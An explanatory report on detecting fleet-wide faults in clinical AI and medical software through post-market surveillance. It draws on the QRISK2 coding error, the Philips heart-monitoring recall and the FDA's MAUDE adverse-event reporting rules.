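# Detecting fleet-wide faults in clinical AI through post-market surveillance

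## What is a fleet-wide fault, and why does one model fail in many hospitals at once?

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) software to read scans, identify bacteria, warn of sepsis and estimate a patient's risk of future disease. Most of these products use machine learning. A developer trains a model on past cases with known diagnoses, then sells the same trained model to many hospitals. In the United States and the European Union, much of this software is legally a medical device, so its manufacturer must meet certain requirements before selling it and monitor its safety afterwards. This monitoring is part of post-market surveillance, the collection and use of safety and performance data after a device is on sale.

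In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes medical devices, collects reports of harm and malfunction, and oversees recalls. The European Union divides this work between notified bodies and national authorities, and has no central agency that authorizes devices. Notified bodies are mostly private organizations that national governments designate. They assess all but the lowest-risk devices and issue the certificates those devices need for the CE mark, the label that allows a product to be sold in the EU. National authorities then supervise devices in use and receive reports of serious incidents.

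The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices now has 1,614 entries, up from 1,451 a year earlier (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them. The 510(k) route, which is open to devices substantially equivalent to one already on sale and usually requires no new clinical trial, brought 1,553 to market. The software consultancy IntuitionLabs dates the 1,614 total to the FDA's update of September 4, 2026, and notes that the agency warns the list is not comprehensive. Each entry is a product, so the total doesn't show how many hospitals use each one.

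A fleet is all the sites that run the same model or software service. A fleet-wide fault is a defect or loss of accuracy with one shared cause that affects most or all of those sites, while a local fault comes from conditions at one site, such as its scanner settings or its mix of patients. If a model does badly at only one of twenty hospitals, the cause is probably at that hospital, but a decline at all twenty probably comes from the model or something else they share. Staff at any one hospital cannot tell from their own cases which kind of fault they are seeing.

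When a seal wears out in an infusion pump, the patient in that bed is at risk, but the pump in the next room runs normally. Hardware can also have shared defects from a poor design or a bad batch, but parts wear at different rates, so the failures tend to be spread out over time. Copies of a model do not wear out, and they all give the same wrong answer to the same input. If a manufacturer runs the software centrally, there may be only one copy, and an error in it can affect every customer, as with a Philips heart-monitoring service that missed events for two years. American surveillance was not designed for such faults. It grew out of a system for hardware such as stents and hip implants, as Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*.

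### Four causes

The simplest cause is a weakness the model has had from the start. Babic and colleagues describe an automated system that identifies microbes by comparing a sample's test results with a library of known profiles. Most of the adverse-event reports about it (reports that a device may have caused harm or malfunctioned) concern misidentified organisms. Many of those errors appear to stem from gaps in the library, which are the same in every laboratory that uses it.

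Regulators can authorize a device with such a weakness because the evidence at that point is often thin. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial, and found only three that researchers had evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The other devices are not necessarily bad, but with so little testing, a tendency to miss one uncommon type of tumor, for example, may first become apparent in ordinary use.

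A bad update or configuration can break a model that worked well. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* (2026) notes that commercial mammography models receive regular software updates, and a mistake in an update reaches every hospital that installs it. Configuration errors spread the same way. The British case of QRISK2 shows that they can spread unnoticed, although QRISK2 is a conventional statistical formula rather than a machine-learning model.

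QRISK2 estimates a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. The company TPP had built it into SystmOne, a records system for general practitioners. In April 2016, TPP found errors in the code mapping, the step that turns entries in the medical record into inputs for the calculator. The formula worked, but the mapping was giving it the wrong data. In NHS England's letter to the affected practices, *In full*, David Geddes warned that scores since 2009 might be wrong wherever the calculator had filled in its fields from the record. Doctors who cleared the fields and typed the values by hand were unaffected, as were users of the online version. The British device regulator, the MHRA (2016), found that the errors made some scores too high and others too low, and judged the overall risk to patients low. Geddes noted that a small error matters mainly when it moves a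 patient across the treatment threshold.

The errors affected up to 270,000 patients, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016). Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners, reported that 2,500 practices used SystmOne. That is about 108 patients per practice, accumulated over seven years, and close to the 100 or so that Geddes told the average practice to expect. A single practice probably had little chance of noticing the errors. A score of 17% looks ordinary even when the correct score is 21%, and nobody can check a ten-year forecast against the patient's outcome until ten years have passed.

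A model can also go wrong without any change to its code or settings, because the patients or the data change at every site together. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* recorded one such case, in which the arrival of COVID-19 raised the share of patients setting off a sepsis model's alerts from 9% to 21% within weeks. Such changes are called drift, which means a change over time in a model's inputs, its outputs, or the relation between its inputs and the true diagnosis.

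Statisticians separate the main kinds of drift with a little notation. Let *x* stand for a model's inputs and *y* for the true diagnosis. Then *p*(*x*) is the mix of inputs the model receives, and *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of each diagnosis given a particular input. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, use these definitions:

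- Covariate shift: *p*(*x*) changes and *p*(*y* | *x*) stays the same. Older patients start coming for screening, or a new way of acquiring images alters how they look.
- Concept drift: *p*(*y* | *x*) changes and *p*(*x*) stays the same. The same readings now go with a different diagnosis or outcome, for example because clinical practice or a guideline has changed.

In label shift, a disease becomes more or less common but looks the same in those who have it, as with seasonal flu.

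Covariate shift can do harm even though the relation the model learned still holds, because the model learned it only approximately, and mostly from the kinds of patient who were common in its training data. If the mix moves toward patients who were rare there, the model has to work where its approximation is worst. Covariate shift can be detected sooner than concept drift because it shows up in the inputs, which a hospital has on the day of the exam. Detecting concept drift requires confirmed diagnoses, which may take months or years to arrive. Real events often involve both. For example, COVID-19 changed who was in hospital and what a fever was likely to mean.

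Much drift is local. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models* (2025) found shifts at one hospital when it changed how many blood tests it ran for heart failure and for clotting. No shift followed when two other hospitals adopted a more sensitive blood test for heart damage, so a change in equipment is not by itself a fault. Other shifts need correction. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that researchers ran Google's mammography system at 12 sites of Britain's National Health Service, without letting it affect care, and found a shift large enough that the system's decision threshold needed resetting.

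The last cause is a defect in a component that several products share. More and more developers start from a foundation model, a large general-purpose model trained on broad data, and adapt it to a clinical task. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports DeepHealth's September 2026 announcement that the FDA had cleared software of this kind, which marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. Nothing suggests that this product is faulty. But if several manufacturers built chest X-ray tools on one foundation model that handled images from portable machines poorly, all the tools could inherit the flaw. The affected fleet would then include products with different names and makers.

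The component can also change after the product is finished. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA expects many devices based on generative AI to depend on third-party foundation models. It asks how device makers can detect and respond to updates of those models, and mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA also floats a voluntary file in which a model's developer would describe the model to the agency. Even then, each device's sponsor would have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently, Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports. A company may therefore be responsible for a device whose model another company changed.

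### A hypothetical screening fleet

Real cases rarely come with complete numbers, so this example is invented. Suppose 100 hospitals use the same model to read breast-screening exams. Each hospital performs 10,000 exams a year, and 5 in every 1,000 are of women with cancer. The model's sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom it flags, is 90% until a fault cuts it to 80% at all 100 hospitals.

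| Per year | One hospital | Fleet of 100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exams | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Cancers | 50 | 5,000 |
| Missed at 90% sensitivity | 5 | 500 |
| Missed at 80% sensitivity | 10 | 1,000 |
| Extra misses from the fault | 5 | 500 |

How many of these model misses become missed diagnoses depends on whether a radiologist also reads the images and how much they rely on the software.

All the figures are invented, though the cancer rate is close to real rates. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) reported that screening at 12 German sites found 5.7 cancers per 1,000 women without AI support and 6.7 with it. The 90% sensitivity is generous. In a retrospective test on British mammograms with 39 months of follow-up, Google's system had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Measured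 sensitivity depends heavily on how long researchers wait for missed cancers to be found.

### Why shared errors are different

On average, a hospital is no worse off with a shared model than with its own. Suppose any model has a one-in-ten chance of having this fault in a given year, which is again an invented figure. If the 100 hospitals use 100 independent models, the expected number of extra misses is 100 × 0.1 × 5, or 50 a year. If they share one model, it is 0.1 × 500, which is also 50.

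The number of extra misses varies much more from year to year with a shared model. With independent models, about ten hospitals have the fault in a typical year, and the chance that more than twenty have it is less than one in a thousand. The yearly total stays near 50 extra misses, with a standard deviation of 15. With the shared model, there are no extra misses in nine years out of ten and 500 in the tenth, which gives a standard deviation of 150.

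For *n* hospitals, each with standard deviation σ, and a correlation ρ between any two of them, the variance of the total is *n*σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]. Here σ is 1.5. If the hospitals are independent, ρ = 0 and the standard deviation of the total is 15. If they share the fault perfectly, ρ = 1 and it is 150. Real fleets fall somewhere in between, because local settings and patients make the fault milder at some sites and worse at others. Even a correlation of 0.1 gives a standard deviation of about 50.

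Correlated failure also defeats the most natural way to find a fault, comparing hospitals. A single hospital whose model has gone bad stands out from the others. When the models at all 100 hospitals decline together, each looks normal beside the rest, and the decline is visible only in comparison with the fleet's own past. If the weakness was present from the start, even that comparison fails, because there was never a better period. However, the evidence all points to one cause, if anyone gathers it, and a single correction can repair every site.

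### From an error to a correction

Gathering that evidence and acting on it take several steps. Someone has to notice an error, attribute it to the software, and report it. Someone else has to combine the reports from different sites, and then a manufacturer or regulator has to act. Errors lost at one step don't reach the next, so the losses multiply. If half the errors make it through each of the first three steps, only one in eight is reported and can be combined with the others.

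The fault is hard to notice because a cancer the model misses looks like a normal exam on the day. The miss comes to light when the woman finds a lump or returns for her next screening, and by then the exam may be a year or two old. Dolin and colleagues observe that the true diagnoses needed to check a model are often late, costly or unavailable, and that serious harm may already have occurred by the time clinicians detect a decline in the model's performance. In the hypothetical fleet, the fault causes each hospital to miss one extra cancer about every ten weeks.

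It is also hard to attribute a missed cancer to the AI, because people miss cancers too. A radiologist who looks back at the old image may blame dense tissue or a colleague's bad day. Babic and colleagues distinguish between deaths during the use of a device, deaths due to the device, and deaths due to its AI component, a distinction that applies well beyond mammography. Someone who cannot tell these apart may file a vague report, or none. The reports that are filed then have to be pooled. Five puzzling misses at one hospital look like an odd year, and the defect is apparent only to someone who can see that 100 hospitals each had the same five.

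In the QRISK2 case, the response was fairly fast once TPP had identified the errors in April 2016. The calculator was off in May, and the MHRA confirmed a fix on June 9. The faulty scores went back to 2009. According to Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*, the MHRA had the tool switched off and also set out to investigate whether it should have stayed active for so long.

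## How did one heart-monitoring service miss events for two years?

In the QRISK2 case, the fault was in the software that fed data into a sound formula. Philips' heart-monitoring service failed at a later step, after its software had detected abnormal heart rhythms. From July 2022 to July 2024, some of those rhythms never reached the technicians who were supposed to check them, and so never reached a doctor.

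### From the patch to the doctor

Some abnormal heart rhythms, or arrhythmias, last only minutes and may not occur during a visit to the clinic. Doctors therefore send patients home with a wearable monitor that records an electrocardiogram (ECG), the trace of the heart's electrical activity, for up to 30 days. Philips sells this service as Mobile Cardiac Outpatient Telemetry, or MCOT. Innolitics' *Braemar Telemetry Patch System* reproduces the description that the manufacturer, Braemar, gave the FDA before the agency cleared the patch in July 2016. Together with Philips' own account of the service, it gives the normal path:

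1. Four electrodes in the patch pick up the ECG, and a sensor sends it by Bluetooth to a handheld monitor.
2. An algorithm on the monitor looks for arrhythmias, and the monitor sends ECG data over the cellular network to a monitoring center.
3. Technicians at the center look at the traces and decide whether they agree with the algorithm.
4. The technicians notify the doctor of urgent events, using criteria the doctor has set. Other findings go into daily reports and a final summary.

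The central software, the Monitoring Service Application, takes in the ECG data, analyzes them and displays events for the technicians. CardioNet (2005), the company that developed the system, already described a similar arrangement, with technicians reviewing data in an application of almost the same name.

In Philips' *MCOT (Mobile Cardiac Outpatient Telemetry)* (2022), a brochure for doctors, the company promised that certified technicians would review every report. It also advertised 100% sensitivity for episodes of atrial fibrillation lasting at least 30 seconds, based on a standard archive of test recordings. That figure describes the algorithm alone. For the service as a whole, the share of real events that reach a doctor is roughly

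share detected × share routed to a technician × share the technician passes on.

Even if the algorithm detects every event, the service will deliver only 90% of them if the software fails to route one in ten (an invented figure).

### What stopped working

The application did not route some incoming ECG events to a technician because a step called "Secondary Analysis" was off, according to the FDA's database record of the recall, *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024). Neither Philips nor the FDA has explained what the step did. Its name suggests a second pass over the data from the patient's monitor, perhaps to decide which events a person should see, but that is a guess.

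Some of the lost events were medically significant. The FDA's public notice about the recall, *Outpatient Telemetry Correction*, lists atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), pauses in the heartbeat, abnormally fast rhythms starting in the upper or lower chambers, and second- and third-degree block, in which some or all of the signals from the upper chambers fail to reach the lower ones. An algorithm had identified these episodes, and some met the criteria for notifying the doctor. Philips' *Get insights powered by our SmartDetect algorithm* reports that 87% of the company's emergency notifications led to a phone call, an office visit or a trip to hospital. In most cases, then, a lost notification probably meant that nobody followed up.

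Doctors had little reason to notice the missing events, because other events still came through and the reports kept arriving. If every event had vanished, customers would have complained within days. A doctor who hears nothing about a patient usually assumes that nothing is wrong, and in this service that assumption was usually correct.

The FDA lists software versions 6.5 to 7.4 as affected. The step seems to have stayed off through several updates, so any tests Philips ran before each release either did not cover the problem or did not expose it.

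### Did the disabled step use machine learning?

Philips has marketed the service as AI. It calls the detection algorithm SmartDetectAI in the brochure, though just SmartDetect elsewhere. In a May 2024 press release, issued while the fault was still ongoing, it referred to "the AI-powered data platform behind MCOT".

In the 2016 filing, Braemar said that the detection algorithm, SmartDetect, ran on the patient's monitor and was the same one the FDA had cleared in an earlier device in 2010. The disabled step was in different software, at the monitoring center, and there is no public information about whether it used machine learning.

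The case is relevant to clinical AI whether or not the service used a trained model, because a trained model would have failed in the same way once it was off. Testing a model's accuracy does not show whether its output reaches anyone. AI software for reading scans also depends on other systems to select the right exams, send them to the model and put the result where a radiologist will look. A setting that drops some exams before they reach the model can do as much harm as a model that misreads them.

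### How many people did it affect?

The FDA gives the quantity in commerce as about 130,000, "with 41,282 customers (1 software copy used)". Because a single copy served customers across the United States and Puerto Rico, counting the units sold, the usual way to measure a recall's size, is almost meaningless here.

It is unclear what the 130,000 refers to. Fierce Biotech's *FDA elevates Philips cardiac telemetry recall over unflagged ECG alerts* describes it as the number of patches distributed, but it could also be the number of patients or prescriptions, since Philips offered to reprocess data by prescription. If it is the number of patients, the average customer had about three affected patients in two years, far too few for even a doctor who suspected a problem to see a pattern.

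The FDA knew of 109 reported injuries and 2 reported deaths related to the fault. It has not said in how many of these cases the missed event caused the harm. The reports are not a full count, because a doctor can report a missed arrhythmia only after learning of it. Even if all 111 reports came from different customers, they involved fewer than one customer in 370. The FDA put the recall in Class I, its most serious class.

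The FDA lists the cause as "use error", which sounds like a mistake by a doctor or patient. Philips (2025) calls it a "software configuration issue" in the application that processes data from the wearable device. The two descriptions are consistent if someone on the company's side set up the application wrongly. That seems the most likely explanation, but neither Philips nor the FDA has said who turned the step off, or why. The FDA can revise the cause until it closes the recall. For now, a search of its database only for recalls caused by software design would miss this one.

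Philips also states that the recall covers its Event Diagnostic Service, which the FDA's notice does not name. So the fault apparently affected both services, as can happen when products share a component.

### How did the fault come to light?

Philips has published one sentence on how it found the configuration issue. The company wrote that, "acting fast on post market surveillance signals", it "proactively identified" the issue and reported the correction. If so, surveillance eventually worked, but Philips has not said what the signals were. They might have been complaints from doctors, adverse-event reports, an internal audit or a technician's observation that the numbers looked low.

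It is also hard to judge how fast the company acted without knowing when the first signal arrived. The public dates are these:

| Date | Event | Months since the fault began |
|---|---|---:|
| July 2022 | Some events stop reaching technicians | 0 |
| July 2024 | The affected period ends | 24 |
| November 20, 2024 | Recall begins, in some accounts | 28 |
| December 18, 2024 | Philips sends customers a correction letter | 29 |
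| January 13, 2025 | Philips and the FDA announce the recall publicly | 30 |

Sources differ on when the recall began. MedTech Dive took the November 20 date from the FDA's database, and Medtech Insight's *Two Deaths Linked To Philips Recall of Heart Monitoring Software* also puts the start in November. The database record now says the company initiated the recall on December 18. The FDA may have corrected the entry, or Philips may have sent more than one letter, since the record also mentions an updated communication to customers.

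The longer gap is between the end of the affected period in July 2024 and the recall letter, nearly four months by the earlier date and about five by the later one. Philips may have found the fault in July and spent the autumn working out whose data it had affected. Or someone may have switched the step back on during routine work, and the company may have realized only later that there had been a fault. The public documents are consistent with both accounts, but detection would have taken two years in the first and longer in the second.

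The FDA has not said when the 109 injury reports came in, so it is unclear whether they helped Philips find the fault. If many came in before July 2024, they may have prompted Philips to act, and the question would be why it needed so many. If they came in after the December letter, when doctors first had a reason to look, they played no part in finding the fault.

Anyone who tried to report a missed event may have had trouble naming the right product. Many medical devices carry a unique identifier, which the FDA uses to connect reports about the same device. The recall record for the Monitoring Service Application lists this identifier as "N/A". A doctor would more naturally have blamed the patch than the application, or not blamed a product at all.

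Little has come out since. *Defective Software Linked to Patient Injuries and Deaths*, a law firm's page, tells patients they may have a product liability claim but cites no filed case. The FDA does not appear to have published a warning letter about the fault. Its *Warning Letter* (2025), sent to Philips that September, concerns three other sites, which make ultrasound equipment and hospital software. At the Dutch site, inspectors found that staff had traced 11 complaints about newly identified malfunctions in a cardiology program to coding problems but had not escalated them to the company's defect-tracking system. The FDA later judged Philips' reasons adequate for the sample of defects it reviewed. The letter is not evidence about the heart-monitoring fault, but it illustrates how a manufacturer can receive a complaint and not escalate it.

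### A count that could have shown it

The simplest check would have been to count the events arriving at the application each day and calculate the share that reached a technician. Philips has not said whether it tracked that share, so the discussion below is inference and its numbers are invented.

Suppose 10,000 events arrive each day and 95% normally go to a technician. The rest might be duplicates or noise. If chance alone caused the daily variation, the number reaching technicians would have a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.95 × 0.05), or about 22. If a step then stopped working and the share fell to 90%, technicians would see 500 fewer events, a drop of about 23 standard deviations on the first day. Real data would vary more because of weekends, new patients and network problems. But even if the standard deviation were ten times as large, the drop would be more than twice that size,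 and it would recur each day.

The check is weaker if the loss is small. If the fault removed only one event in a thousand, technicians would see ten fewer a day, well within the normal variation. Counting each rhythm separately would help. If those ten were all cases of third-degree block, and technicians normally saw 40 such cases a day, the shortfall would be obvious within about a week.

Philips could also have sent a recording of a known arrhythmia through the live system every day and checked that it appeared on a technician's screen. Unlike the daily count, this test does not need a period when the system worked properly for comparison, so it could catch a step that had never worked. It would help only if the test recording took the same route as the missing events.

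Neither check requires a verified outcome, meaning a later-confirmed diagnosis that staff can compare with the model's output. That makes this fault much easier to detect than the one in the hypothetical screening fleet, where a missed cancer may take a year or two to surface. The fault also began at a definite time, and one company ran the software and held every customer's data, yet the fault lasted two years. If the algorithm had instead slowly become worse at recognizing atrial fibrillation, events would have kept reaching technicians at about the usual rate, and neither count would necessarily have changed.

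### Who has to tell the patients?

Once Philips knew about the configuration, it could easily restore the service. There was one copy to correct, customers had nothing to return, and Philips says no device needed a software update. The service was working normally by the time of the company's January 2025 statement.

Correcting past results was much harder. Philips still had the ECG data and could reprocess them, but it left that choice to the doctors. According to the FDA, a practice that receives the letter has to log in to a website, acknowledge the letter and review a list of its affected patients. It then chooses whether Philips should reprocess the data for all, some or none of them. For each patient chosen, Philips posts either a "Delta Summary Report" showing the changes or a notice that nothing has changed, and emails the practice.

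Philips does not contact the patients. Their doctors are responsible for telling those affected by the fault and for changing their treatment if necessary. If reprocessing reveals an event that should have triggered an urgent call in 2022, the practice gets no urgent call now. The event appears in the summary report, which someone at the practice has to open and read.

Doctors are involved because they know which patients have since had a diagnosis, had another test or died, and because an unexplained message from a device company about a missed arrhythmia could greatly alarm a patient. But the correction then depends on tens of thousands of separate practices. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80% of practices log in, and that those practices request reprocessing for 80% of their affected patients and read and act on 90% of the new reports. The correction then reaches 58% of the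 patients who need it. Neither Philips nor the FDA has published the real figures, so we don't know how many patients have learned that their monitoring missed something.

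## What must be reported in the United States, and what do the reports contain?

The FDA's counts of injuries and deaths related to Philips' heart-monitoring fault depended on people filing reports. Federal rules determine who must file them, and the core rules date from 1995. The reports go into MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), the FDA's public database of adverse-event reports on medical devices. Kale, Dattani and colleagues (2024) note in *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* that AI devices have no reporting process of their own and use the general one for medical devices.

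### Who has to report, and to whom?

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (21 CFR Part 803, 2021) puts duties on manufacturers, importers and "device user facilities". User facilities include hospitals, nursing homes, outpatient surgery centers and other outpatient centers for diagnosis or treatment, but not doctors' offices.

| Who reports | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction | Deadline |
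|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital or other user facility | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer (to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown) | No duty | 10 work days |
| Importer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | To the FDA | To the FDA | To the FDA | 30 calendar days |

A serious injury is one that threatens life, does permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. It is reportable if the device may have contributed, even if it was not the main cause, and user error counts as well as defects. These criteria are broad on paper, and a cancer that grew for a year because software failed to flag it could well meet them. But nobody has to report an event if a qualified person, such as a doctor or a biomedical engineer, could reasonably conclude that the device did not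 contribute. That conclusion is easy to reach for a missed cancer, since radiologists miss cancers too.

The empty cell in the table matters a good deal for AI, because it means hospitals don't have to report malfunctions that harm no one. If the software misses a tumor but the radiologist catches it in time to prevent harm, the hospital doesn't have to report the miss, even though it is just as informative about the software as one that hurt somebody. Doctors' offices don't have to report even when a patient is hurt. A cardiologist in private practice who learned that Philips' service had missed an arrhythmia could have sent the FDA a voluntary report, as any health professional or patient can, but did not have to.

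Each deadline starts on the day the hospital or manufacturer becomes aware of the event. A hospital becomes aware when its medical personnel obtain information that reasonably suggests a reportable event, and a manufacturer usually becomes aware when any employee obtains such information. If a hospital takes its full 10 work days and the manufacturer its full 30 calendar days, the FDA hears of a serious injury about six weeks after the hospital's staff recognized it. In the hypothetical screening fleet, missed cancers are discovered so late that most of the delay comes before any deadline starts.

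Manufacturers have only 5 work days to report when a reportable event requires action to prevent "an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public health", or when the FDA has asked in writing for 5-day reports on events of that kind. This rule suits fleet-wide faults better than any other in Part 803, because the manufacturer may learn of the need for action from any information, including a trend analysis. A company that saw its software's detection rate fall at all its customers, and knew the fall had harmed patients, might therefore have to tell the FDA within a week. But the rule does not require the company to run a trend analysis.

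Manufacturers must also investigate each event and try to obtain whatever information the hospital left out. If they fail, they have to explain why. The government's continuously updated online edition still had these duties in June 2026, in eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*

### When is a wrong answer a malfunction?

A device malfunctions when it fails to meet its performance specifications, which include every claim in its labeling, or otherwise fails to perform as intended. The manufacturer has to report a malfunction if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury.

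This works well for a pump that stops, but badly for a model that everyone expects to be wrong some of the time. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives a healthy patient an 80% chance of having a disease. That may not be an error, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the device gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly miscalibrated, and no one could tell that from a single result.

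Missed cancers in the screening fleet raise the same difficulty. Suppose the labeling claims a sensitivity of 90%. Any single miss is consistent with that claim, because the model is expected to miss one cancer in ten. When the fault cuts sensitivity to 80%, the device no longer meets its specifications and is malfunctioning under the regulation's definition. But 500 of the year's 1,000 misses would have happened without the fault, and a patient's file doesn't show whether hers is one of them. A conscientious person who judged each miss separately could decide not to report any of them.

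Babic and colleagues seem to go slightly too far in arguing that drift currently cannot be reported to MAUDE because it is not an adverse event. If a manufacturer knows that drift has taken a model's accuracy below what its labeling claims, and the errors are dangerous, it has a reportable malfunction. But to know this, the manufacturer has to measure accuracy in use, and the labeling has to contain an accuracy figure. Few such figures are public. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) found a sensitivity in only 166 of the 691 decision summaries they read, the documents in which the FDA presents the evidence behind an authorization.

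A model can also meet its specifications and still do badly for some patients. Suppose, with invented figures, that sensitivity is 93% for nine-tenths of the women with cancer and 63% for the other tenth, perhaps those with an uncommon type of tumor. The overall sensitivity is 0.9 × 93% + 0.1 × 63%, or 90%, as claimed. In the fleet of 100 hospitals, the smaller group has 500 cancers a year, and the model misses 185 of them, while a doctor relying on the label would expect it to miss 50. Because the model is performing as designed, a manufacturer could reasonably conclude it has no malfunction to report.

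Other problems never produce an event to report. Babic and colleagues describe a triage tool that doctors find useless and ignore. None of the doctors would think to report it as a malfunction, so the manufacturer and the FDA may never learn that it does not work.

### What MAUDE contains about AI devices

Babic and colleagues matched the FDA's list of AI devices against MAUDE. Their dataset has 943 reports and covers 823 devices that the FDA authorized from 2010 through 2023. In November 2024, Lin and colleagues ran a similar search for reports on 691 devices that the FDA authorized between 1995 and July 2023.

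| | Babic and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|
| Devices | 823 | 691 |
| Reports | 943 | 489 |
| Malfunctions | 857 (91%) | 458 (94%) |
| Injuries | 84 | 30 |
| Deaths | 2 | 1 |

Lin and colleagues found only about half as many reports, even though their list goes back further and they searched later. The extra devices on the other list had little time to accumulate reports, so most of the gap probably comes from how the researchers matched reports to devices. If two careful teams can differ this much, a hospital's safety officer will also find it hard to search for reports on a single product.

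Both datasets contain few reports for the number of devices they cover. Lin and colleagues found none for 655 of the 691 devices. In an earlier count, *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found 215 reports under product codes for stand-alone software from 2015 to 2019, or about one in 24,000 of the 5.1 million reports MAUDE received on all devices in that period. The count leaves out software inside other equipment.

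The reports are also concentrated in a few devices. In Babic and colleagues' data, 319 concern the microbe-identification system with gaps in its library, and 275 concern DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor, which consumers use with a phone app. Together these make up 63% of the total. The paper also states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Its table does not seem to support the 98% figure. The four product codes with the most reports account for 776 of the 943, or 82%, and four devices could exceed that share only if their reports were spread over more than four codes. The reports are concentrated on either figure, but the discrepancy makes the comparison with devices without AI less reliable.

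Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these two products are bad. Their makers may be more diligent about reporting. The products may also draw more reports because users can check the results quickly. A laboratory can test a sample again and a person with diabetes can prick another finger, but nobody can promptly check a mammogram that the software has passed as normal. Most AI devices are for radiology, so if this explanation is right, MAUDE is least informative about the most common type of clinical AI.

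Clinicians also tend not to report device problems of any kind. Kale and colleagues say the reasons include not connecting the event with the device, not knowing how to report it, and working where nobody else reports anything. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey*, which pooled surveys of health professionals, found that about 45% had encountered an adverse event involving a device and about 17% had ever reported one. These averages are rough because the surveys varied enormously. Kale and colleagues expected reports of indirect harm from AI, such as a delayed diagnosis, to be especially rare.

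### Do the reports describe the right thing?

Babic and colleagues' data include two deaths, both of people who used the DarioHealth monitor, and no one attributed either death to an AI device. In November 2018, a user's spouse reported the death to the company, and it later became clear that the device had nothing to do with it. In the other case, from February 2019, the family told the company that the user had many health problems, and nothing indicated that the monitor was involved.

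Injury reports also need careful reading, because the event type doesn't show whether an algorithm, a person or a cable was at fault. In January 2019 a hospital patient had a negative result from HeartFlow, a service that analyzes heart scans. The patient later had serious chest pain, a further scan showed that the result had been a false negative, and doctors urgently sent the patient for cardiac catheterization. HeartFlow's investigation found that one of its analysts had made a mistake and that the software was not at fault. Babic and colleagues consider "injury" the wrong category for this event. But under the regulation a device can contribute to an injury through user error, so HeartFlow seems to have been right to report it.

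Many of the glucose monitor's 231 malfunction reports also involved user error, such as an expired cartridge of test strips. The WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets staff monitor patients' heart rates and alarms remotely, had only two reports, and both described emergency alerts that never reached the intended recipients. Nobody suffered severe harm. The failure was much the same as the one at Philips, but ranking products by number of reports would have put WAVE near the bottom.

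Reading the narratives helps but is slow. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which researchers read 266 reports on machine-learning devices and found actual harm in 16%, consequences for the delivery of care in 9%, and near misses in 4%. Since hospitals have no duty to report near misses, the 4% is a poor measure of how often staff catch an error in time. According to Babic and colleagues, the study also found that user errors and the way people applied the devices in practice were particularly likely to cause harm.

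### Which missing details hide a shared cause?

Suppose ten reports describe tumors that the same product missed. To find out whether the misses share a cause, an investigator needs to know which hospitals they came from, when they happened and which version of the software was running. If ten hospitals had misses soon after installing the same update, the update is the most likely cause. If all ten misses come from one hospital and span several versions, the cause is more likely to be something about that hospital, such as its scanner or its mix of patients. Misses at many hospitals and under every version suggest a weakness the product has had from the start. The product will always miss some tumors, so without these details the investigator can't tell whether the ten misses are related.

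**Software version.** The regulation requires a report to include the device's brand name and a model, catalog, serial, lot "or other identifying number", but it doesn't list the software version separately. A reporter can add the version, but nothing prompts them to. The model and lot numbers are usually enough for a hip implant, but two reports about AI under the same brand name may concern models that behave differently. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorized radiology AI devices had received software-version updates.

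**Device identifier.** Reports should also include the unique device identifier that appears on the label or package. One part identifies the manufacturer and the specific version or model. The identifier could largely make up for the missing version field if every update had a new one and reporters copied it correctly. A radiologist who sees only the software's marks on an image may not know where to find it. Schneider (2020), in *Study calls for proactive surveillance of device AEs*, reports that hospitals had struggled to get the identifiers into their electronic records. Madris Tomes, a former FDA analyst, was then urging the agency to enforce the inclusion of the identifier on every report and to stop redacting it from the public version.

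**Event location.** Babic and colleagues found no event location in any of the 943 reports; the field was blank in 369 and read "No information" in 574. Carelessness is probably not the main reason, because manufacturers, who file most reports, are not required to give the location, though hospitals and importers are. The field was also empty in 90% of reports on devices in general. Even a complete entry would give only the kind of place, such as a hospital or a home. The FDA is not allowed to reveal which hospital filed a report, except in a few circumstances such as an enforcement action.

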